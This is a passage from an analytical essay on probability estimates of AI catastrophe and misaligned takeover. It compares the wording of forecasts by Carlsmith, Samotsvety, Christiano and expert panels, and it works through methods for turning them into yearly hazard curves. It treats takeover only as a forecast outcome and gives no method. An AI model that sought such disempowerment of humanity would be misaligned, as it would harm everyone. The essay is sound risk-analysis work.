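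Carlsmith's main reply is that direct estimates rest on the same assumptions without showing them. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion, Carlsmith argues that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires. Laboratory evidence supports this: Tversky and Kahneman's professional forecasters gave a detailed story, judged as a whole, a higher probability than one of its parts. Someone who estimates the probability of an AI takeover after vividly imagining one could make the same mistake. The chain at least shows that Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mostly about the fifth step, which readers couldn't learn from the 5% and 1% figures alone.

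Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, assigning them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, so halving the number of steps barely changed the result. This is a weak test because Carlsmith was used to the longer version and deliberately kept the answers consistent. A better test would randomly assign people to three groups and give one group the six steps, another the three steps, and the last only the final question. None of these reviews did that. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to use chains of steps to locate disagreements and to treat the multiplied probabilities as one estimate among several, perhaps a low one for people who consider most of the steps likely.

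### What other well-known figures refer to

Most forecasters known for a single probability didn't publish a chain of conditional steps, so readers have to infer the time horizon and the condition from the wording.

| | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Bensinger's survey, 2021 | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | None | None | 30% (median) |
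| Samotsvety, 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over | By 2100 | No catastrophe before APS systems exist | 25% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI of any kind | None | AGI by 2070 | 38% |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | Powerful AI is built | 20% |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | Powerful AI is built | 46% |
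| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | None | 25% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | None stated | Over 10% |

Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. One question, about harm from too little technical safety research, had a median of 20%. The questions gave no date, so the answers cover all future time and should be higher than the same people's answers for 2070 or 2100. The outcome is also broad, because a future could be wonderful and still be drastically worse than it might have been. One respondent who answered 50% noted that the wording could even cover a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, since humanity would then miss its benefits. On a narrower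 reading, that person's answer was about 15%.

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions. Eleven members' estimates of the probability of misaligned takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds. The result was 14% for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining.

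Samotsvety's 25% estimate assumes that no earlier catastrophe occurs, but this condition makes little difference. If the chance of an earlier catastrophe were 5%, the unconditional figure would be about 24%. The gap between the 25% and the group's 38% estimate doesn't isolate the effect of assuming AGI, because the question behind the 38% also dropped the deadline and counted every kind of AI catastrophe.

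The 59 safety leaders also had a median of 25%, but they were attending a summit on existential risk, so most had already concluded that the danger was serious. The question they answered did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad in itself. The superforecasters had a similar doubt about Carlsmith's sixth step.

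The leaders' median date for even odds of AGI, which they defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033, and none gave a date later than 2045. For most of them, a horizon of 2100 therefore includes at least half a century after AGI, so assuming that AGI arrives would probably change their answers little. Samotsvety, using a different definition, gave AGI only a 73% chance by 2100. To reach an overall estimate of 25%, someone with that view would have to think AI considerably more dangerous than someone sure of AGI would have to.

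Christiano, a researcher who works on aligning AI with human goals, counted from the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete. The 20% estimate for most humans dying includes 11% from an AI takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars. The 46% estimate adds other ways of ruining the future, including takeovers that leave people alive and permanent dystopias. A headline could fairly report either number as Christiano's probability of doom.

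Converting Christiano's estimate to a probability for a calendar year requires a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, as with other estimates counted from arrival. Someone who shares his 20% and gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 must put less than 10% on those deaths by 2036, because powerful AI arrives by then in only half of the futures, and in most of those, part of the ten-year window falls after 2036.

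The Center for AI Safety reported in September 2026 that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. Hubinger may well be more alarmed than Christiano, even though 10% is half of Christiano's 20%, because Hubinger's estimate concerns a more extreme outcome and a period that has already begun.

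### A lower threshold can outweigh a shorter horizon

Probabilities are usually lower for shorter horizons, but a lower threshold for catastrophe can more than offset this. The highest figure Saeri and colleagues found, 21.5% by 2030 for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, is above the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave to an AI catastrophe by 2100.

The tournament required about 800 million deaths, a far higher threshold than Saeri and colleagues' $100 billion mark. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so a single AI disaster as expensive as that hurricane would pass the $100 billion mark. Saeri and colleagues had planned to set the mark at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot, because some of the risks on their list already cost more than $10 billion each year.

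The Delphi figure is about 61 times the 0.35% that the tournament's AI experts gave for 2030. Moving the tournament's horizon from 2030 to 2100 raised the AI experts' answer only 34-fold. The threshold is only part of the reason for the 61-fold difference, since the Delphi experts were different people, answered three years later and assumed no new safeguards. But the same pattern appears within a single group of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, whose answers imply about 16% for the smaller AI disaster by 2031 and 5% for a global catastrophe from AI by 2100.

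Carlsmith's fourth step allows a closer comparison, because it also concerns damage from misaligned AI. Carlsmith's answers give a 14% chance of more than $1 trillion in damage by 2070. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from misalignment by 2030 at about 17%. Their horizon is 40 years shorter than Carlsmith's, but their financial threshold is a tenth as high. They could also count deaths or harm to democracy.

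The Delphi figures pose the opposite problem to estimates built from conditional steps, because a catastrophe in any one of the 24 areas would be enough. If the 18 areas with at least a 10% chance were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. If the same few disasters accounted for the risk in every area, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high combined probability, because they didn't ask about the total and catastrophes in different areas are probably correlated. They could have obtained the total by also asking for the chance of a catastrophe in at least one area by 2030.

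## Turning differently worded estimates into one hazard curve

We can compare differently worded estimates of AI catastrophe by turning each person's answers into points on a curve of cumulative probability, then calculating the yearly hazard between those points. To do this, we match the outcomes, turn every answer into a probability by a date, remove or add conditions, repair inconsistencies, compute the hazards, and then combine the results across people. We combine them last because a group average can hide individual mistakes or take a shape that nobody in the group believes in.

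### One person's answers

Estimates of different outcomes should be plotted on separate curves, because no fixed multiplier converts one into another. In the 2022 tournament figures that Hadshar reports, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 100 times their median for extinction by that date, but for 2100 the ratio was 5.6. A single multiplier would therefore distort the shape of the hazard curve as well as its height.

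Suppose that Dana, an invented respondent, answers three questions about a single outcome in mid-2026.

| Question | Dana's answer | Points on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, and if it isn't? | 2% and 0.5% | 0.8% by 2030 |
| How likely is one by 2100? If it happens, by what year is it 50% likely to have happened? | 12%, 2050 | 6% by 2050, 12% by 2100 |
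| In what year does the chance reach 5%? | 2055 | 5% by 2055 |

We get 0.8% by assuming that Dana gives rapid progress a 20% chance, then adding 20% of 2% to 80% of 0.5%. If Dana had answered only for rapid progress, we would know that the unconditional figure is at least 0.4%, and at most 2% if Dana considers rapid progress the more dangerous case. To convert an unconditional estimate into a conditional one, we solve the same equation for the conditional probability, which also requires an estimate for the case where the condition fails.

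Estimates given under different conditions can look inconsistent when they aren't, so accounting for conditions comes before correcting inconsistencies. For example, someone can coherently put the probability of catastrophe at 8% by 2050 given rapid AI progress and at 5% by 2100 overall.

Dana's 6% by 2050 and 5% by 2055 do contradict each other. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a rule for such cases, the coherent approximation principle, which Osherson and Vardi proposed. It replaces the stated answers p̂ᵢ with the coherent answers pᵢ that minimize

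Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)².

For Dana, this makes both figures 5.5%. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, suggest that people who learn their beliefs are incoherent may want to move to the closest coherent set. The closest set depends on how one measures distance, and the choice of measure matters a lot for small probabilities.

In the laboratory section, the question's wording inflated one forecaster's conditional answer. This forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance and puts catastrophe at 12% with AGI, 0.4% without it and 4.2% overall, but the first three numbers imply 6.2% overall. If we hold the 50% fixed and change the other estimates as little as possible, in total squared terms, to make them consistent, they become 11.3%, 0% and 5.6%. This removes the risk without AGI, because going from 0.4% to zero counts as a tiny change. Minimizing squared changes in the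 logarithms of the probabilities instead gives 9.9%, 0.4% and 5.1%. This method counts halving any probability equally, which seems more sensible for rare events.

Neither repair recovers the 8% that the forecaster believed before the wording inflated the estimate. The numbers don't show which answer is wrong, so the repair spreads the error over all the answers. Where possible, it is better to show forecasters the contradiction and let them fix it.

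Once the probabilities are coherent, the average hazard between dates t₁ and t₂ is

h = ln[(1 − F(t₁)) / (1 − F(t₂))] / (t₂ − t₁).

If we count to the end of each named year, Dana's hazard averages 0.18% a year until 2030 and 0.24% from 2031 to 2050. It is zero from 2051 to 2055 because the repair made the 2050 and 2055 probabilities equal. Dana surely doesn't expect the danger to pause for five years, so we should merge that period with the one before it. The hazard is then 0.19% a year from 2031 to 2055 and 0.16% from 2056 to 2100.

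### Combining people

Suppose one person gives 3% by 2030 and 1% by 2050, while another gives 1% and 5%. If we correct the first person's answers to 2% and 2% and then average the two people's answers, we get 1.5% by 2030 and 3.5% by 2050, which implies a hazard of 0.10% a year between the two dates. If we average first, we get 2% and 3%, which implies a hazard of only 0.05% a year. The first person's mistake also goes unnoticed, because the averaged probability is higher for the later date, as it should be.

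Missing answers cause a similar problem. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. If a pessimist answers for 2030 but skips 2050, the group's average can be lower for 2050 than for 2030, even though no individual's estimates decrease.

*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* repairs incoherent forecasts and also gives less weight to the forecasters who made them. Such weights have improved accuracy on sports and economic questions. I would trust them less for catastrophes, since someone who answers 0% to every catastrophe question is perfectly coherent and would get a high weight.

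Even when experts give complete and coherent answers, the hazard curve depends heavily on how one pools them. Suppose ten experts each expect a constant hazard from mid-2026 onward, and nine put it at 0.04% a year while one puts it at 2%.

| Pooled chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.3% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
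| Mean of the probabilities | 1.0% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| Mean of the hazards | 1.1% | 5.6% | 16.1% |

The figure for 2100 varies more than fivefold across the rows, even though every row uses the same people's beliefs. The mean of the hazards is the hardest to defend because it gives the pessimist the same weight in 2099 as in 2026, even though 73 years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against a 2% hazard. Individual hazards show what each person expects, but the group's curve should come from the members' cumulative probabilities.

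The choice between the mean and the median is closer. The pessimist alone accounts for 7.7 of the mean's 10.4 percentage points. Adamczewski found a similar effect in AI Impacts' data on when machines will match people, where the ordinary mean roughly equalled the geometric mean of odds calculated after raising every answer below 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90%. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are below 10%, so the differences among them have little effect on an ordinary mean.

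Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when uncertainty about conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention has reason to use the mean, because a one-in-ten chance that the pessimist is right can account for most of the expected harm. The median better describes typical opinion. Publishing both would show readers how much a few high answers raise the mean.

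### Hazards from the panel and the tournament

The table converts the published medians for an AI catastrophe into average yearly hazards. The averaging period starts in mid-2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and at the end of October 2022 for the tournament.

| Average hazard per year | Until 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
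| 2026 panel, no scenario assumed | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| 2022 AI experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| 2022 superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |

For rapid progress, the medians were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The survival probability therefore falls from 100% to 99% in the first 4.5 years, to 95% in the next 20 and to 90% in the last 50, which gives the three hazards in the top row. The difference between the first two hazards isn't meaningful, since a 2030 median of 0.9% would have reversed it. Rounding can't explain the fall after 2050, because the 2100 median would have had to be 14.3% to keep the hazard at 0.21%.

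In the slow scenario, the hazard more than doubles after 2030 and then drops back. The tournament's hazards rise much more after 2030, about 30-fold for the superforecasters and sixfold for the AI experts, and then decline.

The decline after 2050 depends on whose answers one uses. For the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts, the medians Hadshar reports imply that the hazard rises from 0.023% a year before 2050 to 0.028% afterward. For the top fifth of AI experts, it rises from 0.024% to 0.051%. These groups had only 16 and 5 members, but their answers make it doubtful that careful forecasters generally expect the danger to peak before 2050.

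### Why a group's hazard can fall

A falling hazard can reflect a belief that humanity will get through a dangerous period and then be safer, but it can also come from disagreement about how high the hazard is. In the example of the ten experts, each expects a constant hazard, yet the mean of their probabilities is 1.0% by 2030, 4.8% by 2050 and 10.4% by 2100, which implies a falling one. Rounded to whole numbers, these means match the panel's medians for rapid progress.

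The mean's hazard is an average of the individual hazards, weighted by each person's probability that humanity has avoided catastrophe up to that point. At first, the pessimist has a tenth of the weight and the mean's hazard is 0.24% a year. By the end of 2100, the pessimist gives a 23% chance of having avoided catastrophe, while the others give 97%, so the pessimist's weight has fallen to 2.5% and the mean's hazard to 0.09% a year.

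Demographers know this effect well. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explain in *Heterogeneity's ruses* that the members of a population at highest risk tend to leave it first, so the overall pattern can differ greatly from any individual's. For example, released prisoners become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. That could happen even if no individual's risk changed, because those most likely to reoffend tend to return to prison early. Vaupel and Yashin warn that taking such patterns at face value can lead to bad policy. One such mistake would be planning to relax AI safeguards after 2050 because a group's hazard falls then.

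The panel's figures are medians, and the expert in the middle can differ from one date to another. If every expert expected a constant hazard, the same expert would be in the middle at every date, and the hazard implied by the medians would be constant too. More generally, if no expert expected the hazard to fall at any point, each would place at most a third of their cumulative hazard up to 2100 in the first 24.5 of those 74.5 years. At least half the experts gave 10% or less for 2100, so they would have to give 3.4% or less for 2050, and the median for 2050 could be no higher than that. The actual median was 5%, so some experts must expect the hazard to fall.

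The medians don't show how many forecasters expected a decline. In principle, one person in the middle could be enough. By the same reasoning, the 2022 superforecasters' median for 2050 could have been as high as 0.77% without any of them expecting a decline, and it was 0.73%.

A single forecaster's hazard can also fall even if they don't believe the danger will pass. Someone who gives the pessimist a 10% chance of being right, and the nine others a 90% chance, will report the same curve as the group's mean. Their hazard falls because decades without a catastrophe would suggest to them that the danger was low all along. Survey designers could separate the two beliefs by asking people whether AI will be less dangerous in 2080 than in 2040.

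### Separating arrival from danger

A hazard curve combines a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive with a forecast of how dangerous it will be. The sum over arrival years used earlier for HLMI separates the two, and it becomes an integral when time runs continuously. Let f(a) now be the density of arrival dates, meaning the chance of arrival per year around time a, and let G(T − a | a) be the chance of a catastrophe within T − a years of an arrival at time a. Then

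F(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(a) G(T − a | a) da.

This leaves out catastrophes that less advanced AI causes. Let B(t) be the chance of such a catastrophe by time t if advanced AI has not yet arrived, and let A(T) be the chance that advanced AI arrives by T in the absence of an earlier catastrophe. If AI may never arrive, A(T) levels off below 100%. The full model is

F(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(a) [B(a) + (1 − B(a)) G(T − a | a)] da + (1 − A(T)) B(T).

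The expression in square brackets covers a catastrophe before or after advanced AI arrives. The last term covers futures in which advanced AI arrives after T or never does.

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers to its two-step question about AGI imply a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Suppose AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, AI poses no such risk before then, and any catastrophe happens immediately. The risk of catastrophe is then 4% by 2050 (10% of 40%) and 8% by 2100.

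If the same 10% is spread evenly over the century after AGI arrives, each year with AGI adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. The expected number of years with AGI is 4.7 by the end of 2050 and 37 by the end of 2100, assuming the chance of arrival grows steadily between the surveyed dates. The risk is then only 0.5% by 2050 and 3.7% by 2100.

The delay also reverses the direction of the hazard curve. If catastrophe is immediate, the hazard averages 0.17% a year until 2050 and 0.09% a year for the rest of the century. If the risk is spread out, the average rises from 0.02% a year until 2050 to 0.07% a year afterward. Two people who agree on when AGI will arrive and on its total danger can therefore differ eightfold on the risk by 2050 and disagree about whether the hazard is rising or falling.

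A small risk from less advanced AI raises these totals only modestly. Adding a hazard of 0.02% a year before more advanced AI arrives raises the immediate-catastrophe estimates from 4% to 4.4% by 2050 and from 8% to 8.7% by 2100. That hazard is close to the panel's figure for the period until 2030 if progress is slow.

### Moving the arrival date

Some forecasters now expect advanced AI much earlier than the panel did in spring 2026. That November, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That milestone is more demanding than the panel's definition of AGI in most respects, though the panel also set a limit on cost.

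If we keep the 10% immediate risk and change only the arrival forecast, the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2027 is 3.5–6.5%. Under the panel's forecast, the chance is only 2% by 2039 and doesn't reach 3.5% until the 2040s. The total for the century can't rise nearly as much, because even certain arrival would raise it only from 8% to 10%.

How much near-term risk rises also depends on how quickly the danger follows AI's arrival. The table compares the panel's forecast with an extreme case in which AI is certain to arrive at the end of 2027.

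| Arrival | The 10% risk | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's forecast | Immediate | 4% | 8% |
| Panel's forecast | Spread over a century | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Certain at the end of 2027 | Immediate | 10% | 10% |
| Certain at the end of 2027 | Spread over a century | 2.3% | 7.3% |

Lifland and colleagues' forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately and substantially slowing AI development. Someone who gives such a slowdown a 30% chance, and thinks it would delay arrival beyond 2027, would lower the 35–65% to about 25–46%. The immediate risk by the end of 2027 then falls to 2.5–4.6%.

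Arrival forecasts can also change quickly. The biggest reason for the November update was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They call their analysis of what the model got wrong highly preliminary.

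### When the danger depends on the date

The calculation so far assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. The panel's experts would probably reject that assumption, since they wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. In the model, G(T − a | a) can account for this by varying with the arrival date a. Suppose the immediate risk is 20% if AGI arrives by 2039, 10% if it arrives from 2040 to 2050, and 5% if it arrives later.

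| Immediate risk on arrival | Panel's forecast, by 2050 | Panel's forecast, by 2100 | Certain arrival at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at any date | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| 20%, 10% or 5%, depending on the date | 6% | 8% | 20% |

With the panel's arrival forecast, both assumptions give exactly 8% by 2100. Two people who hold them would also both put the risk at 10% if AGI arrives by 2100. But if they learned that AGI was coming early, the first would raise their estimate for the century to 10% and the second to 20%. With the AI Futures Project's forecast, the second person would put the risk by the end of 2027 at 7–13%.

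Replacing just the arrival forecast in an old estimate is safe only if the person who gave the estimate thinks AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. A survey could check this by asking for the risk if AGI arrives in 2028, in 2040 and in 2060.

### What the answers cannot determine

The panel's rapid-progress medians of 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 determine the average hazard between those dates, but not the hazard in any single year. The risk could be the same every year, or all of it could fall in 2031 or in 2050, so the probability by 2040 could be anything from 1% to 5%. Similarly, if the arrival forecast gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, the chance by 2030 could be anything from 0% to 20%. If AGI's arrival carried an immediate 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe by 2030 could then be anything from 0% to 2%. Drawing a smooth curve through the surveyed points requires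 an assumption about how the probability is spread across the years.

The estimates don't determine the risk after the last date they cover. If the panel's hazard of 0.11% a year continued beyond 2100, the chance of catastrophe by 2200 would be 19%. It would stay at 10% if the hazard dropped to zero, and could be much higher if the hazard rose.

Stated estimates also only loosely limit the risk under conditions nobody asked about. Suppose someone puts catastrophe by 2100 at 5% and the chance of a strict international treaty on AI at 20%. Their risk given the treaty could be anything from 0% to 25%. Separate estimates for rapid and slow AI progress don't narrow that range unless the person also says how the treaty relates to the pace of progress.

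Readers also can't work out the component probabilities from an overall estimate, as the answers to Carlsmith's six steps showed. To separate the chance that advanced AI arrives from the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does, a survey has to ask the same people about both.

### The charge of false precision

Some critics think the estimates are too poor to be worth converting into a hazard curve. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones. Nobody has anything comparable for extinction from AI, so they consider the published estimates "feelings dressed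 up as numbers".

One argument is that a track record can't help much with rare events. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never answered below 1%, it would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% confident of telling which was better. A strong record on ordinary questions therefore can't show whether a superforecaster's hazard estimate of 0.0012% a year is right or far too high. Pooling forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because forecasters may share biases.

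The spread of answers supports their case. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the middle half of the tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Those figures convert to average hazards of 0.003% and 0.16% a year, which differ by a factor of about 50, so the second digit of any hazard in this section is meaningless.

The best reply is that converting estimates shows whether two people disagree, and about what, even if the estimates are inaccurate. The person who says 4% by 2050 and the person who says 0.5% may have the same view of AGI's arrival and total danger, but a reader couldn't tell that from the original numbers. People who avoid giving numerical estimates also still make judgments about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and that a 15% chance of doom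 is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. These claims have no more past cases to support them than the estimates do.

The objection also has more force against the arrival model's estimate of risk on arrival than against its arrival forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones if the definitions are clear, because such forecasts resolve often enough to show who is good at them. Evidence of that kind, such as Todd's scoring of recent predictions, can correct the arrival forecast, but it can't settle whether the risk on arrival is 10% or 0.01%.

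This is a reason not to base a cost–benefit calculation on any single curve. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI to structure scenarios instead of optimizing around point estimates, much as defence planners prepare for a serious contingency without first agreeing on its probability. They also want more conditional questions, because officials can't tell from a bare probability whether a given policy would change it.

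Anyone who publishes a curve can show its uncertainty by shading a range around it, as Adamczewski does for AI Impacts' timing forecasts. The shaded range contains the middle half of respondents. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, it runs from 1% to 60%, with a median of 20%. A hazard curve for catastrophe would need an even wider range relative to the curve's height, and separate versions for immediate and delayed danger.
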